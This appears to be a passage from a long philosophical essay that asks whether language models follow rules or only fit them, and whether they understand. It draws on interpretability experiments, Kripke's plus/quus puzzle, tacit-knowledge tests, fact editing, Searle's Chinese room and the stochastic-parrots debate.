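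The network can't update the board move by move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It has to deal with many moves at once, and local rules that add to or subtract from one another's evidence may be close to the best available solution.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the next positions very accurately. They then asked whether it had acquired Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is

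$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant.

They gave the network a little training on a new task and observed how it extrapolated, rather than probing the finished network for the force. A learner with few examples has to rely on what it already assumes, so if the network had organized its knowledge of orbits around forces, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the rest. Its predicted forces were badly wrong, and a formula fitted to them did not resemble Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) recounts that up to 20 billion tokens of training data made no difference.

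The network could predict orbits without learning the law of gravity because the training task didn't require it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' elliptical paths decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will be next without any idea of force. The 2026 follow-up reports that a transformer did come to represent forces when, among other changes, it could see only the most recent positions, so it couldn't fit a curve to the whole history. The earlier failure was therefore a result of the training set-up and is weak evidence about what transformers can represent. But the orbit study does show that accurate prediction, even over a huge number of cases, is poor evidence that a network has found the underlying law.

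### Are world models and heuristics rivals?

When Vafa and colleagues applied their method to Othello, the networks extrapolated mainly according to which moves were legal. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is compatible with the discovery of the board inside the earlier network, because a network can use the board for the predictions it was trained to make without relying on it when learning something new. Editing the board tests the first of these uses, and the extrapolation experiment tests the second.

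A network can have a world model and still use heuristics to build that model and act on it. The Othello network represents the board fairly accurately, and it seems to build that representation from a great many rules that are only roughly right. Finding a world model in a network therefore doesn't contradict Hinton, who always claimed that networks learn features and soft rules together.

The two ideas do compete when "world model" means something compact and general, like the rules of Othello. A network with one rule for trapping discs should do equally well on ordinary and strange positions and in every part of the board, whereas a network with thousands of local rules should go wrong where few of them apply. The evidence from chess is mixed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela's network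 represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This is more than recognizing promising patterns, but the evidence covers only certain positions, and the network may well rely on heuristics in the rest of its play.

### From soft steps to exact results

Hinton has long accepted that one round of parallel computation is not enough for everything people do. In 1990 he distinguished intuitive inference, in which a network settles on an answer in one go, from rational inference, which takes a series of such steps, each setting up the next. His soft rules belong to intuitive inference. On this view, deliberate reasoning is a sequence of intuitions whose intermediate results must be stored.

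Multiplying 23 by 71, his example of a problem unsuited to brain-like computation, is easy with pencil and paper. One recalls that 23 × 7 is 161, adds a zero to get 1,610, and adds another 23 to get 1,633. Each step requires only recall or a small sum, and the intermediate results are written down. A language model can work in the same way by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so the number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take. That limit was the difficulty with long chains of variables and with updating the Othello board.

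Small errors add up, however. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, an argument of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Checking changes this completely. Suppose a checker catches every wrong step and the model tries again until the step passes. At 90 per cent per step, the whole argument then takes about 111 tries and is certain to be right. Even if the checker lets through one wrong step in a hundred, the argument is right 89 per cent of the time. (This assumes that a second try has a fresh chance of success. A model with a fixed misconception will repeat the same mistake.)

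Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a language for writing proofs. A small program verifies every step of a Lean proof by hard rules. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems by an internal model, which also wrote a Lean version of each argument. The problems come from fields such as high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about 2,000 dollars at its Sol model's prices.

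These results settle one part of the dispute. A proof must be completely correct, so they show that systems built on neural networks can produce long, exact and original arguments. Soft rules don't make this impossible, although they might for a network that has to answer in a single pass.

Lean doesn't explain how the model discovered the proofs. It confirms that a step is valid, but a valid step may not lead to a proof. If there are ten valid steps to choose from at each of 100 points, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences, and something has to pick out the promising ones. For these ten problems, the Lean version also came after the model had found correct proofs with whatever checking its own written reasoning provided.

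The proofs are much weaker evidence about the mechanism. According to OpenAI, an earlier result on the unit distance problem in geometry came from a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, so purpose-built mathematical machinery is an unlikely explanation. But the same proof could come from a vast collection of soft rules that suggest good next steps or from exact internal procedures for tracking variables, and training has probably produced some of both.

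We can't learn much about how the model found the proofs by reading them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one of the ten papers spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea as if it were obvious. He adds that the Lean proof gives him no understanding. If the model worked by intuition, as Hinton describes it, we would expect ideas to appear without explanation, but human mathematicians also leave out how they found their proofs. To learn where the idea came from, researchers would have to intervene on the model while it was working. That would likely be difficult, since accounting for the word "her" in a much smaller model took 150 parts.

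## Does conforming to learned regularities count as following a rule?

The proof checker Lean checks each step of a proof against rules that its programmers wrote down. A language model that writes a proof satisfying those rules may not contain a written list of them. Whether the model follows the rules depends on what following a rule requires, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

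### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from grammars with different rules. Both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. Both fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because it helps cause only their speech. A planet's motion also fits the law of gravity, though the planet doesn't follow that law.

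Two different grammars can generate the same English sentences, so native speakers' behavior fits both. Quine thought neither grammar guides these speakers, because being guided by a rule requires knowing it and being able to state it. By this standard, people who put "little" before "red" but can't say why are not following a rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that rules could guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker was unconsciously using. If one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC, Quine thought asking the speaker which is right would not help, because we don't know what our own question means. King argues in *Quine and Chomsky*, against the general consensus, that Chomsky did not adequately answer this challenge.

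A language model can fit a rule without being guided by it, even when the rule is in its prompt. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models a procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time and told them to write out every intermediate state. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, the open model Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those. The other 66 answers fit the rule, but their written steps contained mistakes, so something else must have helped to produce the right total.

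A network can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 out of 214 word problems. It then had to apply these formulas to new quantities, and got 181 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 when the researchers greatly extended the scale of the numbers. Much stronger models exist, so this is not a limit on networks in general, but it does show that stating a rule, producing answers that fit it and carrying it out are three separate abilities.

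### Plus and quus

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil gets as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that".

Saul Kripke turned this into a sharper problem in 1982. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

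$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that agrees with her past usage is 5.

Kripke accepted that the suggestion is crazy, but it is hard to say which fact makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets the speaker consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, so the problem isn't poor memory. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But she has only ever counted heaps of limited size, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", and about any further instruction for applying the method.

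An answer to the sceptic must pick out addition from all the functions that fit the past answers and explain why she *should* say 125, not merely why she will.

Looking inside a network makes the choice between functions much easier. A network that computed quus would need some part that detects numbers of 57 or more and forces the answer to 5, and researchers could find this part and switch it off. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 has no such part, and it accepts so few pairs of numbers that researchers can list all its answers. A large language model accepts far too many prompts for such a list, but its internal workings can still provide evidence for or against a quus-like rule.

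A network's weights can't show what its answer should be. Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 113 gave 45 for 100 + 50 instead of 37. The weights would explain exactly how it got 45, but they wouldn't make 45 a mistake. We could just as well say that the network correctly computes a function that matches modular addition everywhere except for this pair. We call 45 a mistake because the researchers wanted the network to do modular addition.

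### Is a disposition enough?

One reply to Kripke is that a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. A trained network's dispositions are unusually definite, because its fixed weights determine how probable every answer is for every prompt. But the reply has several problems.

People aren't disposed to give any answer when asked to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break on a distant planet even if nobody could get it there, so perhaps people are likewise disposed to add numbers they could never read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would still be the same sort of object on the planet, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A language model also has a limit on the length of text it can take in.

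The practical limit may come much sooner. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers compare this to the problem of plus and quus. People also make more mistakes in longer sums, so errors alone don't show that a model has learned the wrong function. A sudden collapse just beyond the training lengths is better evidence, because tiredness or carelessness would normally cause a gradual decline.

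Mistakes are a harder problem for the dispositional reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and therefore says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions settle what he means, then he means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct. By the same reasoning, a language model that gets some sums wrong is correctly computing a different function. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers that people give in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics reply that even in those conditions someone could mean a quus-like function and keep giving the sum by mistake, unless "normal" already includes meaning addition.

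Training does not supply the missing standard for a network. A language model learns to predict text, so where the text contains a wrong sum, training favours the wrong answer. In the experiment with mislabelled digits that Hinton described to Sana, we likewise count the network as right when it reads a 7 as a 7 despite a wrong training label, because we judge it by how people read digits, not by what it was trained to output.

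David Lewis thought that quus was a less natural thing to mean than plus because its definition needs an extra clause. Training similarly often favours simple functions, especially when researchers keep the weights small. This may well explain why networks learn plus and not quus, but it doesn't explain why a network that did learn quus would be making a mistake.

### Correction by a community

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, particularly in simple cases, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* applies the same idea to colour words. We judge that somebody means green by "green" if she uses the word as we do. On this view, a shared practice of teaching and checking makes an answer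 correct.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can reproduce the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where other people can evaluate and correct what one does. But people correct language models, and the models often change their answers and give reasons for them. Current models also meet Kripke's condition for Jones, that his answers agree with ours, at least for ordinary sums. If they still don't follow the rule, taking part in the practice must require more than agreement and openness to correction.

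Barman and colleagues suggest that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is measured only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. This difference holds for tests but is less clear in daily use, where a user's correction can affect the rest of a conversation, although it normally leaves the model's weights unchanged.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), a study of norms in groups of AI systems, offers a more precise proposal. It counts a regularity as a norm only if members of the group maintain it by affecting something that other members care about, or at least act as if they care about. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different regularities, as countries have with the side of the road they drive on. To test whether members maintain a regularity in this way, a researcher removes their means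 of rewarding and punishing one another and sees whether the regularity disappears.

A trained language model would keep writing "the little red house" even if nobody reacted, so by this test nobody is currently maintaining the pattern in the model. Human habits often persist without sanctions too, and Anagnou and Salge still count them as norms if the same community maintained them earlier. They allow that a model's regularity may instead be "emulated", meaning that the maintenance happened elsewhere. English speakers maintained adjective order by correcting children and noticing mistakes, and the model learned from their writing. Whether the model's habit counts as a norm therefore depends on whether the model belongs to the community of English speakers, which the test doesn't determine.

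Very simple programs can meet the same criteria. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied from run to run. If mutual punishment were enough to count as following a rule, these programs would be following one, though few people would say they grasp it.

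A pattern can also spread from machines to people. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes that a usage produced by machines becomes a norm when people correct departures from it, expect one another to use it, or write it into official rules. They don't have to know that a machine started it. This makes sense on the communal view, because a norm depends on how people treat a usage, not on where the usage came from.

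The sceptic can challenge the communal answer too, by asking what makes a community's next answer correct when it has also done only finitely many sums. Some philosophers respond that nobody can explain meaning in terms of anything more basic. Crispin Wright and Boghossian found a difficulty even for this response. If following a rule always meant inferring from the rule what to do, making that inference would require following another rule, and so on without end. Wright concluded that in the most basic cases people aren't really guided by anything. If he is right, we can't deny that a network follows a rule just because it doesn't consult one, since in those cases people don't either.

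### One cause for many cases

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies addressed Quine's question about evidence. Evans imagined a language of 100 sentences, made from ten names and ten predicates such as "is bald". One speaker might have learned the 100 meanings separately. Another might have 20 internal states, one for each name and predicate, and combine them. Both understand the same sentences. But if an injury destroyed one of the second speaker's states, she would lose ten sentences, whereas the first speaker would lose only one. The two descriptions therefore fit the same behaviour but make different predictions about damage.

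Under Davies's test for tacit knowledge, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single causal state explains all the cases the rule covers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, follows Davies in calling this state a causal common factor. Because a whole network is a common cause of everything it does, the state must affect the cases the rule covers and have little effect on others. Researchers can check both by intervening on the state.

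Davies also required the inputs covered by a rule to share some property that engages the common state. He thought networks with distributed representations would fail this requirement, because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that the requirement is too strict for language models. Their vectors for similar inputs lie close together, which may be enough to send the inputs through the same processing.

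In Hinton's family-tree network, this problem doesn't arise for the unit that encodes generation. The unit receives input only from the names, so its activity for Colin is the same whether the question is about his aunts or his father. This single state helps explain answers about many people and relations. If somebody forced the unit to its value for Colin's parents, we would expect the answers to all the questions about Colin to shift by a generation, though Hinton did not try this.

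But the unit supplies only one premise of an inference. To show that the network tacitly knows "youngest generation, and one generation up, so middle generation", we would have to find a common cause in the next layer, but Hinton never displayed that layer's weights. The network doesn't seem to know, even tacitly, the hard rule that a mother's husband is the father. Its answers mostly fit the rule, but it finds Colin's father without first identifying his mother. It also has no common state for the same person in different roles. Hinton acknowledged the general problem in 1986, noting that it is unclear how John in "John hit Mary" is connected to John in "Mary divorced John".

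Davies's test also gives a mixed result for the language models that do arithmetic by separate heuristics. The attention heads involved in every sum only pass the numbers along, and each unit that helps produce the answer covers only some sums. Because no single state explains all the additions, the model does not tacitly know the rule of addition by this test, even when its answers are right. It may still tacitly know many of the narrower rules. The modular network uses the same few frequencies for every sum, so it is much more likely to count as tacitly knowing its rule.

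Hinton's claim does rather well on Davies's test. A network can tacitly know thousands of little rules while merely conforming to the one big rule that a teacher would state. But the test doesn't answer Kripke's question about correctness, because it identifies the rule at work and not the rule that ought to be. If a single state made Smith forget to carry in every sum, he would pass the test for a rule of addition without carrying.

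Whether this counts as knowledge is also controversial. As Budding notes, a belief can usually serve many purposes, while a tacit rule of grammar serves only to produce and understand sentences. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can use that belief to avoid the mushroom, warn a friend or murder an enemy. The causal test does not require this flexibility.

### Laws with exceptions

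Davies's test assumes there is a definite rule to look for. In *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology* (1996), Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that minds may have no exact rules at the level of thoughts. They agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thoughts have parts and structure, and that the structure affects what a person thinks next. But they denied that any program could specify every transition from one thought to another.

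People who want a drink, and believe there is one in the fridge, will usually go to the fridge. But a person may be too comfortable to move, may have promised the last bottle to a guest, or may have just noticed smoke in the kitchen. Horgan and Tienson thought that nobody could list all such exceptions, because almost anything a person believes might matter. They called generalizations of this kind soft laws.

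Hard rules can have exceptions too, if the machine that runs them breaks down. A calculator with a flat battery gives no answer to 2 + 2, but this doesn't make the rules of arithmetic soft. The exceptions that interested Horgan and Tienson occur when everything is working properly, because some other thought outweighs the usual ones. Their account is close to Hinton's description of soft rules, but it includes more structure in the representations than he usually emphasizes.

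Horgan and Tienson argued that exact rules for units and weights don't guarantee exact rules for thoughts, because many slightly different patterns of activity can represent the same thought and lead to different next thoughts. By this argument, a language model isn't a counterexample to their view merely because it runs on a computer that follows exact rules of arithmetic. Evidence from language models gives the argument some support. When McCoy and colleagues edited the structured vectors inside a model, the edits usually had the intended effect, but not always, so the structure they had described didn't fully predict what would happen next. A more detailed description might remove some of those exceptions. However, the modular network follows an almost exact rule at the level of its representations, so Horgan and Tienson's view can't hold for every trained network.

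A soft law may also describe behaviour without guiding it. Saying that thirsty people usually go to the fridge describes what they do, just as the law of gravity describes how a planet moves. To show that a soft rule guides a system, we would still need to find something in the system that produces the regularity.

### Are there any separate beliefs?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some networks contain no separate items that correspond to individual beliefs. We ordinarily assume that beliefs are separate in the sense that a person can gain or lose one while keeping almost all the others, and that one belief can cause an action even when another would have been enough. In their example, Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and that she can meet her research assistant there. She has a reason to do each, but she might go to the office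 only because of the e-mail.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network with four hidden units to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. Then they trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". No unit or weight in the second network stored the extra statement, and its weights differed throughout from the first network's. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored statement caused a particular answer, because the whole network takes part in every answer. They argued that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

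The argument is as much a problem for the word "collection" in Hinton's claim as it is for beliefs. If every rule is spread over all the weights and nothing separates one from another, the rules don't form a collection, and calling their number "vast" means very little.

One could reply, as Daniel Dennett has long argued, that having a belief only requires behaving in a certain pattern of ways. This keeps beliefs but gives up the idea that Alice acted on one of them and not the other, and it leaves only the behavioural reading of Hinton's claim. Andy Clark replied instead that separate beliefs might be visible in a network's patterns of activity, even if they can't be seen in its individual weights. But activity is temporary, and people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else, so a defender of Clark's reply has to say that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to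 produce the pattern.

A mathematical reply is that facts can share all their weights and still be separable. Suppose a network uses the same two weights to store the locations of two landmarks. The code for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1) and the code for the Brandenburg Gate is (1, −1). The network multiplies each number in the code by the corresponding weight and adds the results. An output of 2 means Berlin, 4 means Paris and 6 means Rome. With weights of 3 and 1, the tower gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is Paris, and the gate gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is Berlin.

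To move the tower to Rome, we change the weights to 4 and 2. The tower now gives 6, while the gate still gives 2. Every weight has changed, but only one fact has. In general, if $k$ is the code for a subject and $v$ is the output we want, the new matrix of weights is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The edit doesn't change the answer for another subject if the two codes are at right angles, as they are here. If the codes overlap, the change partly carries over. When a different wording gives the tower the code (1, 0.9), the answer goes from 3.9 to 5.8, so the edit works for the paraphrase too. But the answer for another landmark in Paris, with the code (1, 0.5), goes from 3.5 to 5, which is halfway to Rome, although nobody meant to change it.

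### Editing a fact in a language model

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to real language models. To locate a fact, they disrupted a model's activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This pointed to layers of ordinary hidden units in the middle of the model. They then changed the weights in one such layer to insert a new fact.

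Budding describes an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Afterwards, the model wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited part was a causal common factor, and therefore that some language models have tacit knowledge of facts. These results are also evidence against the claim that distributed storage makes it impossible to change one fact at a time.

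Successfully editing a fact in a network is limited evidence that training stored that fact separately. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in layers where the search had not located the fact. An edit may therefore succeed by overriding the old fact rather than replacing it. For the same reason, Budding cautions that a fact may be spread over several layers, some of which duplicate the work of others.

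The network that learned to trace variables through short programs is a better answer to Ramsey and colleagues, because nobody inserted anything into it. On many programs, its shortcut and its general procedure would both have given the right answer, just as Alice had two reasons for going to the office. Researchers could distinguish the shortcut from the general procedure by intervening on the network, and they found that it mostly used the shortcut.

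Other evidence is less favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a small language model into parts and found that few seemed to matter for any one token, but that disturbing the others in the worst combinations could change the output completely, much as Ramsey and colleagues would expect. Some of a network's rules are therefore separate enough to form a collection, but nobody yet knows whether this is true of most of what a language model has learned.

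## Does a large store of soft rules amount to understanding?

Hinton claims that language models understand what they say. Buntz (2024) reports in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* that Hinton described to a conference in Las Vegas how the models turn words into features that interact to predict the next word, then added, "that is understanding". His claim does not depend on whether anyone can separate the models' rules.

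### Hinton's argument

Hinton has argued for this in much the same way in lectures and interviews since 2023. The argument has four steps:

1. His small network of 1985 joined two theories of what a word means.
2. Language models work as that network did, on a vastly larger scale.
3. People work in the same way.
4. People understand language, so language models understand it too.

The family network combined two theories of word meaning that look like rivals. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are similar because both stand for large, carnivorous cats. In the other, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. The network used relations between names to learn features of people, then used those features to work out relations, including a few it had never seen. The evidence for this is good, but it covers only 24 names and 12 relations.

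The evidence for the second step is also fairly good, since researchers have found learned features inside language models and changed the models' answers by editing those features. In the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol, Hinton stresses that the small network stored no sentences, yet could complete sentences it had not seen. He says the same of large models, but in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce about 600 passages of its training data word for word. The model did not store those passages as strings of text, but since it could reproduce them exactly, the difference hardly matters.

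In a lecture in Hobart in January 2026, Hinton explained how features interact by comparing words to Lego blocks that have thousands of dimensions and can change shape to fit their neighbours. Someone who hears "She scrummed him with the frying pan" for the first time knows at once roughly what "scrummed" means, because only a few kinds of verb fit with the other words. On this view, understanding a sentence means finding shapes for all its words that fit together.

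The third step is mostly analogy. When the comedian Jon Stewart suggested in October 2025 that language models only perform a statistical exercise, Hinton asked him how he decided what word to say next. Stewart had no idea, according to the transcript in Ludditus' *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, and Hinton told him that he did it pretty much the same way as the models. Stewart can't rule this out by introspection, but that doesn't make it true. Hinton also argues by elimination. He told Mitchell that translation ought to have suited symbolic AI better than any other task, since it turns one string of symbols into another, but neural networks outperformed it there too. This may make language models the best available theory of human language, though that theory could still be wrong.

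Hinton told Mounk that it is a "huge open question" how similar the brain's way of learning is to a language model's. The largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, whereas a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for about two billion seconds, or 50,000 connections per second of life. Because of this difference, Hinton suspects that the brain may use a different learning procedure.

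Two systems that learn differently can still process language in similar ways, and there is some direct evidence on whether people and language models do. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast. The listeners' brain activity carried information about the next word before the speaker said it. GPT-2's vectors, which vary with context, predicted this activity better than vectors that represent a word the same way in every sentence. So people seem to predict words, and something in their brains varies with context roughly as the vectors do. But any system that kept track of what words meant in context would probably show some such correlation, whatever its mechanism.

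The fourth step also assumes that people understand because of how they choose words. Even if models choose words in the same way, people's understanding might depend instead on something that models lack, such as having seen and handled the things they talk about.

### Is good prediction enough?

Hinton also argues, without relying on a comparison with people, that predicting words *really* well requires understanding the text. He told Mounk that a table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but that if the text so far is a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, so predicting it well requires understanding the question.

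He is right that a table could not predict text well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A good predictor therefore has to generalize, but it doesn't necessarily have to understand, because there are many ways to generalize. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits without the law of gravity did so very well, with much less insight than one might have expected.

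The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to this argument in a blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*. Gelman thinks Hinton is wrong about people rather than about chatbots. In research meetings, Gelman often does something like autocomplete himself. A colleague describes a problem, it reminds him of a related one, and he says what comes to mind, which is often useful. At some point, though, he has to stop and reason carefully, a change he compares to going from jogging to running. If he can say many useful things with only a shallow understanding of a problem, then training a system to produce the right words doesn't force it to understand.

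In one reply, a commenter called Bob cited the psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon thought that people who practise a chain of reasoning eventually turn it into a single quick association. Gelman's remarks in meetings may therefore seem effortless only because he did the hard thinking years ago. Bob also pointed out that a chatbot can't answer sensibly or use pronouns correctly unless it keeps track of who did what to whom.

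Hinton, like Gelman, distinguishes quick intuition from slow reasoning, but he regards careful thought as a series of intuitive steps, while Gelman regards it as a different kind of process. Gelman says the two feel different, which is weak evidence about how either works. Language models have since written original proofs, which shows that repeated prediction can achieve at least some of what careful thought can. But Gelman is right that fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding, because people can converse fluently without thinking very hard.

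### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program can't be enough for understanding, even if its answers are perfect. He imagined himself following a computer program by hand. In the version quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the person in the room lacks, so running the program can't give it understanding either.

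In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) separates whether a machine can think from whether it could think *just* by running a program. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks because of its biology. But he expected simulated understanding to be no more real than a simulated fire, which doesn't burn anything.

Whether the rules are hard or soft makes little difference to this argument. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton says that neural networks aren't computer programs at all, because people program only the learning procedure and the network then extracts its structure from data. This is a good point about where the knowledge came from, but once training is over, the man in the room could run the network too, by multiplying and adding with a list of weights instead of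 following a book of instructions. A model with eight billion weights needs about 16 billion such steps for each token, so at one step per second he would take about 500 years to produce each token, and he would learn no more Chinese than he did from the book.

The usual answer is that the man is only a part of the system and that the whole system understands. Searle replied that the man could memorize the instructions and do all the work in his head. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thought the whole system would then be inside the man, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply assumes that no process inside a person can do something the person can't, which isn't true in general. Most people's visual systems work out distances from slight differences between the images in their two eyes, but few people could do the geometry themselves.

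By 1990 Searle also had to answer connectionists. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of one unit in a network and passing signals to the others. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle concluded that the gym doesn't either. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, calls this a fallacy, and it is hard to disagree, since English speakers understand English even though none of their brain cells does.

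Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of Scientific American (1990). They agreed that traditional symbolic programs were unlikely to produce a mind, but thought machines built more like brains might. They pointed out that a gym with a person for every connection in a brain would need about $10^{14}$ people, more than 10,000 times Earth's population. They saw no reason to trust anyone's intuition about what such a crowd could understand.

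They also compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark because the man waves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about $10^{15}$, to produce visible light, but a nineteenth-century sceptic might have taken the darkness to refute the theory. Someone who does a network's sums by hand may likewise be too slow for the result to look like understanding.

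This comparison undermines Searle's confidence but doesn't show that a network understands. Physicists could calculate how fast the magnet would have to move, but nobody has a comparable theory of understanding. Whether a program can understand depends largely on whether understanding is like addition, which a simulation actually performs, or like fire, which it only represents. If understanding consists of making the right connections between ideas, a program that makes those connections understands. If it also requires consciousness, as Searle believed, the question is far harder. Hinton and Nick Frosst, his former student and a founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed on stage in 2025 about how conscious language models are. Hinton thought they were quite close to people, while Frosst placed them between a rock and a tree, according to Kalvapalle (2025) in *Geoffrey Hinton discusses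 promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection, about what the training data contain. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They concluded that a system with access only to the expressions cannot learn this relation, because it has only one side of it.

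They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but after a long time it can predict one person's replies well enough to cut the cable and take that person's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be unable to help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. They tried a similar request on GPT-2, and its answers were useless.

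Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its famous name in 2021, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other matters, including the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in their training data.

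Hinton's reply largely misses this argument. He told Mounk that people who talk about stochastic parrots are typically linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky and think of statistics as a table of phrases like "fish and chips". But Bender and Koller allowed their octopus to be as good at statistics as one likes, so it isn't limited to such a table, and they did not argue that language is innate. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power* is more careful. It grants that describing models as parrots may be roughly accurate as far as it goes, but calls the description deeply misleading.

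A better reply starts from the theory that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. If that theory is even partly true, text contains a good deal of meaning. Robert Wright, who first interviewed Hinton in 1983, admits he thought people would have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, notes that language models develop a detailed system for representing what words mean without ever getting anything like a dictionary.

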